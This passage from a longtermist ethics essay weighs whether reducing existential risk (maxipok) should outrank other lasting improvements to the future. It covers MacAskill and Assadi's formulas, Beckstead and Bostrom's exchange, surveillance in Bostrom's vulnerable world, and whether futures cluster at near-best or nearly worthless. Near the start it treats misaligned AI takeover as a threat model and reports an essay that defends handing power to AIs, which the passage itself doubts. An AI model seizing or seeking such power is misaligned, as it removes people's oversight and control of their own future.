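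*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, is more optimistic. It argues that many effective altruists rate unaligned AI so low because they picture a paperclip maximiser, and that we have no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones. If they aren't, a total utilitarian might consider alignment work nearly neutral, since humans aren't trying to maximise total welfare either. Modern AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a connection to our values that aliens would lack.

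But the AIs that would carry out a takeover aren't a fair sample of all AIs. Their developers presumably tried to stop them from seizing power and failed, which suggests that something else in their values is also wrong. A participant in one forum exchange relied on this point when estimating that AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of a human-run future, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. Those figures are intuitive estimates and should be given no more weight than that, but the argument about selection is a good one. It applies even if the typical AI is conscious and has decent values.

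People also disagree about how easily kindness arises. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter summarises the pessimistic view that human kindness depended on so many accidents that aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and machine-learning systems almost none. The commenter objects that this view assumes kindness is very strange. If kindness is a common solution to the problem of living with others, an AI trained on human behaviour might well have some. But a little kindness would do more for the surviving humans than for the universe as a whole. If an AI gave us the solar system and used everything else for its own purposes, it would be kind to us, but those purposes would still determine nearly all the value of its future.

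An unfamiliar civilisation isn't necessarily a bad one. A 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing power to AIs that pursue the good, even if the result seems alien to us. It argues that human-run futures will probably be far from ideal and that human values will shift over long periods anyway, so the AIs only have to do better than humans would. The essay also suggests a bargain in which present values govern the nearby parts of space while distant regions go to whatever is most valuable. These arguments concern AIs that people have designed to seek the good, so they offer little reassurance about an AI that took control by defeating its designers.

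The value of an AI's civilisation could also be negative. Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, and an AI indifferent to suffering might therefore build vast numbers of workers that feel it. For this reason, some people expect a misaligned takeover to be worse than an empty universe, even without considering who else might have used the resources.

No experiment on present systems can settle these questions, and there is no accepted test for machine consciousness. But the loss is large across most of the range of possible answers. If AIs would achieve 30% of what humans would, a takeover still destroys 70% of the value of a human-run future. The case for alignment requires human control to be substantially better than AI control, but the AIs' civilisation could still have some value. People who expect little from human control would see a smaller loss in a takeover.

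### Where does survival end?

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell's model multiplies the chance of survival by the expected value of the future if we survive, so it needs a line between surviving and not surviving. That line can't be set at exactly zero value, because an AI's civilisation would almost certainly contain something of value or disvalue. With the line at zero, nearly every takeover would count as survival, and almost everything longtermists now do would count as improving the future.

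Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a future as non-survival if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The top of the scale, 100%, is a "best feasible future", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution, which means the person sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. MacAskill and Trammell think this threshold for non-survival captures how people actually use the term "existential catastrophe".

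On this definition, a takeover that kills nobody can still count as not surviving. If the AIs set aside a billionth of their resources for humanity and waste the rest, the future is worth a ten-millionth of 1% even if humanity uses its share perfectly, which is a million times less than the threshold.

But fewer takeovers fall below the threshold than it seems. MacAskill and Trammell use 10% of the best feasible future as an illustrative value for the average future in which we survive. An AI's civilisation would then only have to be a hundredth as good as a typical human-run one to reach the 0.1% threshold. If it were 25% as good, as Christiano guesses, it would be worth about 2.5% of the best feasible future, which is 25 times the threshold. Someone who accepted both figures would have to classify the AI takeover as survival and alignment as improving the future, which the threshold was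 supposed to prevent. It prevents this only for people who already think that misaligned AI would produce almost nothing of value.

A very bad future also counts as survival under this definition. A future worth −20% lies well outside the band around zero, so a future in which an AI filled space with suffering would qualify. MacAskill and Trammell assume that surviving futures have positive value on average, but the label "survival" doesn't show whether a particular future does.

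### What if aliens would have used the same stars?

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that if Earth's civilisation doesn't use the resources of space, nobody will. If aliens would eventually arrive, total extinction would leave the stars for them, while an expanding AI would take some of them. A commenter on Christiano's essay concluded that if valuable alien life could exist within our reach, a worthless AI that spreads is much worse than blowing ourselves up with nuclear weapons.

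Forethought offers three simple assumptions for working this out: humans and aliens make equally good use of resources on average, value grows in proportion to resources, and civilisations that meet split whatever both would have used. Suppose that humanity's share of space would yield 10 units of value if we were alone, and aliens would use half of that space if we never left Earth.

| What happens on Earth | Total value if there are no aliens | Total value if aliens would use half |
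|---|---|---|
| Humans survive and expand | 10 | 10 |
| Total extinction | 0 | 5 |
| A worthless AI expands | 0 | 2.5 |

In an empty universe, extinction and the worthless takeover both lose 10 units. With aliens, extinction loses 5 and the takeover loses 7.5, because the AI takes half of what the aliens would otherwise get and does nothing useful with it.

An AI whose civilisation has some value might make up for this. Let A be the fraction of our resources that aliens would have used, and let q be the quality of the AI's civilisation as a fraction of theirs. The AI gets 1 − A/2 of the resources and deprives the aliens of A/2, so the takeover is better than total extinction if

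q × (1 − A/2) > A/2, which is the same as q > A ÷ (2 − A).

If aliens would have used half the resources, the AI's civilisation has to be at least a third as good as theirs for a takeover to be no worse than total extinction. If they would have used a tenth, about 5% is enough. Under the estimate that AIs would achieve 10–30% of what humans would, a takeover is worse than total extinction if aliens would have used half the resources, and better if they would have used a tenth.

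How much of the cosmos aliens would use is very uncertain. MacAskill and Trammell think there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle our corner of it if no Earth-originating intelligence did. Soares guesses that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, so they would take a long time to reach a great many stars. They might also have lost control of their own AI. Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves that way. If humanity somehow never built superintelligence, he would give evolved aliens a 50% chance of overrunning us and misaligned alien AI a 30% chance. The more often aliens fail at alignment, the less good we should expect to come from stars that we left to them.

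Replacements might also come from Earth. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would develop civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out, since the planet should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Others doubt that evolution would produce a technological culture a second time. If a successor would evolve, a pandemic that kills only humans may leave much of the far future's value intact, whereas an AI that controls the Earth can prevent that successor from arising. The takeover could then be worse for the long-run future even if it killed fewer people.

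These possibilities also create a problem for the threshold for survival. A worthless AI that displaces aliens makes the universe much worse than it would have been without life on Earth. Its effect is therefore no longer near zero, and the takeover would count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to win their argument by reclassifying alignment like this. They propose moving the zero point to the value of a future in which non-sentient AIs spread and pursue a valueless goal, and measuring every other future from there.

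They say that aliens still lower the value of the average surviving future as a share of the best one on this new scale, but their own assumptions don't support that. Suppose that if we were alone, the best feasible future would yield 100 units and the average surviving future 10. If there are aliens who would use half the resources in our absence, humanity keeps three-quarters of the total. The average future is then worth 7.5 units more than a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value, and the best future is worth 75 more. The ratio is still 10%, because humans and the AI displace the aliens equally.

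Moving the zero point also changes whether total extinction counts as survival. In the same example, extinction leaves the universe 2.5 units better off than the worthless takeover does. That is 3.3% of the distance to the best feasible future and 33 times the threshold, so extinction would count as survival even though no intelligent life would remain on the planet. If aliens would put the resources to good use, extinction and the worthless takeover cannot both have zero value, wherever the zero point is set.

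## Does the argument single out catastrophe among lasting changes?

In 2013 Beckstead proposed a case for protecting the future that doesn't depend on where we draw the line between survival and its end. He accepted that the long-run future is enormously valuable, but he denied that this gives existential catastrophe a special place among lasting changes. If he is right, Bostrom's figures support protecting and improving the future in general, and maxipok needs a further argument.

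### The missing comparison

Beckstead sets out Bostrom's argument in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large too.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by amounts that aren't ridiculously small.
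5. If making the most of that potential matters most, and some actions do reduce the risk, then the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

He rejects the fifth step. Bostrom had given reasons for ranking risk reduction above faster development and ordinary help for people now, but had not compared it with other lasting improvements. Without that comparison, the same reasoning can support a conflicting conclusion. If some of our actions can also improve the constitution that later civilisations will live under, it would show that the best action depends mainly on its effect on constitutions, and the two conclusions can't both be true.

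Beckstead grants that preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future a millionth better. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence of the value of working on it, which also depends on how hard the problem is and how many people already work on it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a donor can either raise that chance by one in a billion or make the future a millionth better if humanity survives. The second project does 800 times as much good, although it addresses a much smaller problem.

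His repair changes the last three steps. Some of our actions can alter the world's "development trajectory", a rough summary of how things such as wealth, technology, happiness and culture unfold over time. The best thing to do then depends mainly on how our actions would alter that trajectory. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as one such alteration, so the new conclusion is at least as plausible as the old one, though less specific.

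Many important events change the trajectory very little. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so his work mostly brought the benefits forward. The US Constitution is different because its framers could easily have written another document, and theirs is now hard to replace. Beckstead compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which survives largely because so many people have learned to use it. The changes that interest him would have to last far longer than the Constitution or the keyboard has so far.

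### Losses that are permanent but partial

In the online discussion of his essay, he tentatively described how a civilisation could survive and still permanently fall short. Suppose an early spacefaring society divides the available resources according to individual wealth. If the people who would use them well are poorer, fewer resources ever go to good uses. If good uses receive 40% of the resources instead of 50%, and the other uses produce nothing of value, the future loses a fifth of its value without any disaster.

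A constitution could do similar damage. Its rules might wastefully favour some classes of people, and amending it might require a very large majority that never forms. The waste would then continue even if most people wanted to end it. Technical standards could also stay inferior because switching isn't worth it, much as the United States keeps its traditional units of measurement. He thought any one inferior standard could reduce the possible value by only an extremely small fraction, but there might be many of them.

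One objection was that our descendants will be far smarter than us and can change whatever they dislike, whereas nobody can undo extinction. He conceded much of this, agreeing that people with roughly the right values will probably find and repair most flaws, which is why extinction worries people more. His examples are cases in which later people lack the right values, the votes or a good enough reason to make the repair. He had no estimate of how common such cases would be, and whether they could last for millions of years is a separate question.

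### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom read the essay in advance and replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply beneath it. His first objection was about method. Bostrom argued that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, but will eventually arrive at something like "do what is best", which is indisputable but useless. He called this "perfect sterility". To get a fruitful principle, he wrote, we have to look at the world as well as at our concepts.

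He then pointed out that maxipok already covers many changes of trajectory, because getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. But maxipok doesn't cover the unequal division of resources above, since losing a fifth of the future's value is hardly radical.

For losses of that size, his defence depends on which futures are likely. The concept of existential risk is useful, he wrote, to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they vary continuously and many are about equally plausible, we have to "resort to a more complicated calculation". He had two reasons to expect a sharp division. The first is that extinction is "quite dichotomous", since a species has either died out or it hasn't. The second is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would get closer to the best track over time,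 so the differences between them would shrink. He doesn't argue for this second reason in the e-mail, though his defence depends mainly on it, because the clear line between extinction and survival doesn't show how much the surviving futures differ.

Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. Futures that are worse than nothing are obviously important to avoid. In some scenarios, humanity's values and ability to coordinate might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-run outcome would vary with them. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable, so he suggested aiming for a civilisation that we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible, and to find widely acceptable compromises where it isn't. Pursuing this aim means working on the character of the surviving civilisation, which counts under maxipok only if a worse character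 would lead to catastrophe.

Beckstead agreed that the key question is whether surviving civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome. But he thought that defenders of maxipok need to be highly confident of this convergence, and he was right. Suppose we are 70% confident of it, and in the other 30% of cases a reform would make the surviving future 10% better. If the stakes are equal in both cases, the reform makes survival 3% more valuable in expectation. If the chance of survival is 80%, the reform is worth as much as raising that chance to 82.4%.

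Beckstead and Bostrom were closer on practical methods than this dispute suggests. Lasting improvements are hard to foresee (nobody could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life), and Beckstead thought this gave some support to broad work such as improving education, parenting, science and political institutions, though he admitted that its effects are very hard to estimate. Bostrom answered that maxipok is neutral between direct measures, such as asteroid defence, and indirect ones. Someone who improves schools could therefore be following maxipok if better schools reduce existential risk.

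### Survival and quality in one formula

The "more complicated calculation" turns out to be fairly simple. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people simply waste the time or money they control. The comparison needs four quantities:

- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x.
- P_b is that probability under the baseline.
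- K_x is the expected value of the future if we do x and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- K_b is the same expected value under the baseline.

If we measure value from the level of a future with a catastrophe, so that such a future counts as zero, the expected value of doing x is P_x × K_x. The action's overall impact is the increase over the baseline, which splits into two parts:

P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

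The first part, (P_x − P_b) K_b, is the action's "existential impact", which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future we would otherwise expect. The second, P_x (K_x − K_b), is its "trajectory impact", which is the change in how good that future is multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Someone who strictly follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

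The main example in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how this can go wrong. Advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Let K_b be 100, and ignore all other risks for the moment. Then

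existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1,

trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

The net result is −4, a loss of 4% of the value of a surviving future. Maxipok recommends the world government anyway.

Other dangers don't change this conclusion. If unrelated causes carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, both parts would shrink by a fifth and the net result would be −3.2. With or without that risk, the world government is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5%.

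Whether the loss is permanent matters much more. If the 5% loss had only a one-in-five chance of lasting, and otherwise disappeared quickly, the expected loss would be 1% and the world government would break even. MacAskill and Assadi recommend reauthorisation clauses for major treaties, so that they lapse unless governments renew them. If such a clause worked reliably, it could turn the same world government from a net loss into a net gain.

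Maxipok also gives a different answer if the same expected loss takes another form. Suppose the government would leave life as good as before but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. The net result would again be −4, but all of it would now be existential impact, so the plan would fail under maxipok. Maxipok gives the wrong answer in the original example because the damage there is modest and certain rather than a small chance of total ruin.

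MacAskill and Assadi test maxipok by restating it as a precise claim about the decisions with the highest long-term stakes. The claim is that an action that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must also achieve nearly that share, such as 88%, of the greatest possible existential impact. Refusing the world government is a counterexample, because it is the better choice overall but does nothing for survival.

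In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of the article, one commenter objected that this claim is much stronger than Bostrom's. The commenter argued that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. Before giving up maxipok, the commenter would want proof that better actions exist and practical guidance on finding them. Another commenter thought maxipok was easier to coordinate around, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

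These are reasonable defences of maxipok as a rule for people with little information or for rival governments. They don't support the rule when somebody can estimate both parts of the formula and one is five times the size of the other. Still, Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that nothing in the argument makes reducing existential risk less valuable "in absolute terms".

### Would more surveillance be worth the risk?

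In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined something close to the imaginary world government in the example. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial, mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would cause mass destruction given the means, regardless of the punishment.

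Protection against every kind of black ball would require two capacities that the world now lacks. States would need preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost anyone preparing an attack. The world would also need global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons themselves and to make reluctant states police their own citizens. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

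This system would only need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly rejects and to settle the most dangerous international disputes. Unlike the imaginary government, it wouldn't have to make the world's cultures more alike. The disasters it is meant to prevent are also smaller. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. People alive today have good reason to fear such disasters. But for the far future, doing without the system may be better, because civilisation could recover from many of them and might never recover from a permanent police state.

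Bostrom describes that danger himself. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use constant surveillance to force its views on everyone else. A world government would be a "single point of failure" because, if a sufficiently bad ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also expects subtler harms. People who believe everything they do is on record might become bland and conventional, and a remote world government might drift away from the public interest.

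Maxipok counts some of these dangers and ignores others. Suppose the system would remove a 3% risk of extinction but create a 1% risk of a permanent tyranny with no value. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would rise from 97% to 99%, so maxipok favours building it. But if the system also made every surviving future more than about 2% worse, through conformity or bad administration, it would do more harm than good. Maxipok would still favour building the system because it counts the risk of tyranny but not these smaller losses.

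Governments might not be able to wait for a clear threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. They could build the system early and leave most of it unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even make tyranny less likely, by preventing a more dangerous project begun in a crisis.

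He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball gives us one reason to want these capacities, which we have to weigh against other reasons the paper doesn't examine. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

### Which changes grow with the length of the future?

A change can last as long as humanity does and still add little value. Ord shows why in his chapter on humanity's trajectory, using the curve of value per year. Let τ be the length of the future in years, v₀ the value of a year now, v_τ the value of a year at the end, and v̄ the average. The future is worth v̄ × τ. Ord compares reducing near-term existential risk with four other simple ways of altering that future.

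| Change | What happens | Value added | Does it grow with τ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens δt years earlier | about (v_τ − v₀) × δt | No |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster by a factor γ_t | about (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ_t) × τ | Yes |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount δv | δv × τ | Yes |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a factor γ_v | (γ_v − 1) × v̄ × τ | Yes |
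| Lower existential risk | The chance of survival rises by a factor γ_p | (γ_p − 1) × v̄ × τ | Yes |

The first two formulas assume that faster progress doesn't also bring humanity's end forward.

Edison's light bulb was an advancement. Saving a species from extinction could be a gain, if the species' value is proportional to how long it survives. A gain keeps adding value, but that value may become trivial compared with everything else. If an average future year is a million times as valuable as a present one, a permanent gain worth 10% of a present year improves the future by only one part in ten million. A better division of resources or a better constitution would be closer to an enhancement, because it would improve whatever civilisation later became.

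The formulas for enhancement and lower existential risk have the same form, which supports Beckstead's complaint that the size of the future doesn't favour either. To choose between them, we compare the factors by which they multiply the future's expected value. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 1.0125, so it does as much good as making every future year 1.25% better. One more percentage point would equal a 2% enhancement if the chance of survival were 50%, but only about a 1% enhancement if it were 98%. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have more reason to work on survival, even if they don't assume that all surviving futures are equally good.

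The economics of extinction risk may support the same conclusion. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden's chapter in the same 2025 book as Ord's, concludes that it is not under standard population models.

Ord still sees an important practical advantage in preventing catastrophe. A lasting improvement counts in full only if nobody would have made it later anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first probably brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Many proposed enhancements face the same difficulty, since later generations may well discover better institutions themselves, whereas nobody would be left to reverse an extinction. The best candidates for a true enhancement are therefore changes made shortly before something becomes fixed, such as improvements to the values that will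 guide humanity from then on.

This advantage can be large without being decisive. Suppose a reform would make the future 10% better, but there is a 90% chance that later generations would soon have adopted it anyway. If humanity survives, the reform's expected benefit is about 1% of the future's value. With an 80% chance of survival, that is worth as much as cutting existential risk by 0.8 percentage points.

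## Are futures either near-best or nearly worthless?

Bostrom's 2013 defence of maxipok depended on likely futures dividing fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy, and *Beyond Existential Risk* defines it precisely, in terms of how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe in each way history could go. According to Dichotomy, the possible values of this difference form two clusters, one at or near zero and one at some high positive value, with very little probability in between. Dichotomy also requires that none of our actions can move the outcome outside those clusters.

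Maxipok follows from Dichotomy with two modest further assumptions. We must be able to meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and the differences within each cluster must be tiny compared with the gap between them. Suppose failed futures are worth between 0 and 1 and successful ones between 99 and 100. A better constitution or kinder values could then add at most one unit to the value of a surviving civilisation, and lowering the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point would do as much good.

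Under these conditions, almost all the value of a very good action must come from making catastrophe less likely. So an action that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best at reducing existential risk, as MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of maxipok requires.

This argument only requires surviving futures to be similar in value, not close to the best possible future. If every civilisation that survived ended up with a tenth of the value it could have had, whatever we did, there would still be two clusters and maxipok would still follow.

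At first sight, futures could have any value between these extremes, since a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it wonderful, hellish or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi still take seriously Dichotomy, the view that futures are either near-best or nearly worthless, because societies might converge on the good over time, value might have a low upper limit, or the best things might be so much better than everything else that only they count.

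### Would survivors converge on the good?

On the most hopeful view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value is also good enough to reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A society that passed some ethical threshold would keep correcting its mistakes, and one that fell short would drift towards worthlessness.

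Superintelligent advisers make this more plausible. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse imagine that each person could have AI systems simulate millions of years of their own moral reflection, from many different starting points. The advisers could also resolve factual disagreements and correct errors of reasoning, which cause many moral disputes. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what was valuable and acting on it.

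But good advice helps only people who want it. A dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, a dictator who likes his present aims has a reason to avoid hearing the arguments. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

Forethought argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem strange or even alien to most people, and those who came to believe them might still not act on them. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach exactly the same moral views. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which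 kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Each could then regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

People's broad moral agreement today is weak evidence against this, because the things almost everyone values, such as health and wealth, help with nearly any aim. Someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences can both support a hospital. But if they could redesign minds, the first might want beings in constant bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

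Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either. Some of it came from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other advances came because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't protest or organise, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

One participant in the 2026 forum discussion offered a better reason to expect convergence. People who want to do whatever turns out to be good, but are unsure what that is, can share their evidence and should gradually converge on similar probabilities for each moral theory. Their futures would then be alike whether or not their shared opinion was correct, which is all that Dichotomy requires. The commenter accepted that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens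 and another wants to help cows, more information won't make them agree. Forethought doubts that many people today have the open-ended kind of motivation, so people's motives would have to change before sharing evidence could lead them to converge.

Societies could also converge on something mediocre if competition or cultural evolution pushed them all in the same direction. MacAskill and Assadi reply that later generations should understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them. That may be true of a united civilisation, but it is less convincing for a world of rivals who can't enforce agreements.

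A more economic argument for convergence starts from the fact that people get tired of spending money on themselves. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on personal wants and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each unit of y adds about the same. For example, let the next unit of personal spending add 1,000/x and the next unit of moral spending add 1. Someone with 1,000 units or fewer spends everything on personal wants. Someone with a billion still spends only 1,000 that way, and the other 99.9999% goes to moral aims. Since space settlement and AI could make people millions or billions of times richer than they are now, even a faint wish to do good might govern almost all resources.

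The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that the surplus goes to whichever preference fades most slowly, which need not be a moral one. A person may want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. One person's desire for status fades once they are the richest person alive, but a thousand people who all want to be the richest can use up any amount of resources. Moral aims can also be mistaken; for example, a believer might fill the galaxies with temples to their god.

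Present behaviour gives the argument only slight support. According to Forethought, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, 6% of that income. Much larger fortunes might change this, but the rich will also have new things to buy for themselves as technology improves.

### Does value have a low ceiling?

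Convergence would be unnecessary if a very good future were easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it if they choose. War and environmental destruction have ended, and there is very little suffering among animals or machines. They find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this one for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

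If that intuition is right, moral value has an upper limit. The total welfare of everyone who ever lives could keep growing, but its value would rise ever more slowly towards that limit. A limit also avoids some paradoxes about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, the prize doubles each time a coin comes up heads, so the expected prize is infinite, and someone who goes by expected value alone should pay any price to play. If no prize could be worth more than a fixed amount, the price worth paying would be limited too. With a low enough limit, almost every surviving civilisation would end up close to it, and Dichotomy would hold.

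Refusing to give up a common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, shows only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future near-best only if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. To believe that common-sense utopia is near-best, we would have to turn down even an 89% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Many people probably would, but they may be reacting to the chance of extinction more than judging how good the best future could be.

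The ceiling also has to fall within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, and high enough that the world isn't near it already, because otherwise there would be little to gain by protecting the future.

Anyone who holds this view must also specify what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, then what we should do depends, absurdly, on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have done. The view would also no longer make a good future easy to achieve. In a universe with a million other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so twice as much welfare from our civilisation would be worth about twice as much. Since some 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a utopia confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth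 of what was possible.

So the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. But suffering then causes a problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which vast numbers of beings live long lives of agony. Making it ten times as large seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times as large may not make it ten times better. If badness has no floor, futures in which humanity survives can have any value from the ceiling down to something extremely negative, and the best thing to do might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible.

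If value has a low ceiling but no floor, extinction could even have higher expected value than survival. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one solar system's worth of happiness gets us most of the way to the ceiling, filling every system with misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of that outcome were greater than about one in 10²². Few people would be confident that the chance is lower than that, yet maxipok certainly doesn't imply that anyone should bring about extinction.

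The forum commenter who defended convergence thought such futures very unlikely, because beings who would rather be dead could end their lives. The commenter allowed an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten people who care about it. But this argument works only if the victims are free to die. A digital mind might have no way to delete itself, and its owner might have no reason to provide one.

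Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most other versions of the view make a great future hard to reach after all. If we score good things and bad things separately, each with its own limit, a single star system full of suffering could cancel most of the value of a civilisation spread over all the others. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery is worth nothing. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make it a mostly great future, which is hard to believe.

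### Are the best things a thousand times better?

Dichotomy might hold even if people never agree and value has no ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. If everything else is thousands of times less valuable than valorium, a future in which civilisation doesn't fill space with it is worth almost nothing compared to one in which it does.

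To make this testable in principle, they consider only the uses of resources that a surviving civilisation is likely to choose. They compare the average value of the most efficient of these uses with that of all the others that have positive value. The claim, which they call "Extremity of the Best", is that the others average less than a thousandth as much.

Almost all ways of arranging matter are worthless, but this doesn't support the claim about "likely" futures, because people won't choose among those arrangements at random. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

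Some evidence suggests that experiences differ enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half the respondents reported that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But both writers may well have exaggerated, and a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand, which would take about ten doublings.

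Psychologists have also found evidence pointing the other way. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows Weber-Fechner laws, which say that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. A thousandfold increase in the stimulus therefore adds only about ten times as much sensation as a doubling does. Pleasant feelings may behave similarly. Even so, some kinds of experience could be far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be much less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be vastly better than eating ice cream.

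People's choices seem to count against the best possible experience being a thousand times better than the best they have had. Suppose someone could have either ten years as good as the best experiences of their life so far, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing good or bad on balance. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so someone who thought the best possible experience was several thousand times better than anything they had known should choose the three days. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are either better or at least not clearly worse.

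But nobody making that choice knows what the best possible experience would be like, and we didn't evolve to have it. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes by being eaten, but it can't gain nearly as much in the same time. This may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause in people than great joy. Minds designed for happiness might feel joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

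All this evidence concerns pleasure and pain. If knowledge or the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, we have even less idea whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more willing to say that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, but to show that a great future is a narrow target, they only need to show that few uses achieve half the value of the best one.

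### What if people share the universe or disagree about value?

Like fragile values, a factor of a thousand makes the future all or nothing only if a single power controls it. Suppose that one group controls 30% of the reachable galaxies and uses them in the best way, while everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per galaxy. The future is worth

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.3007,

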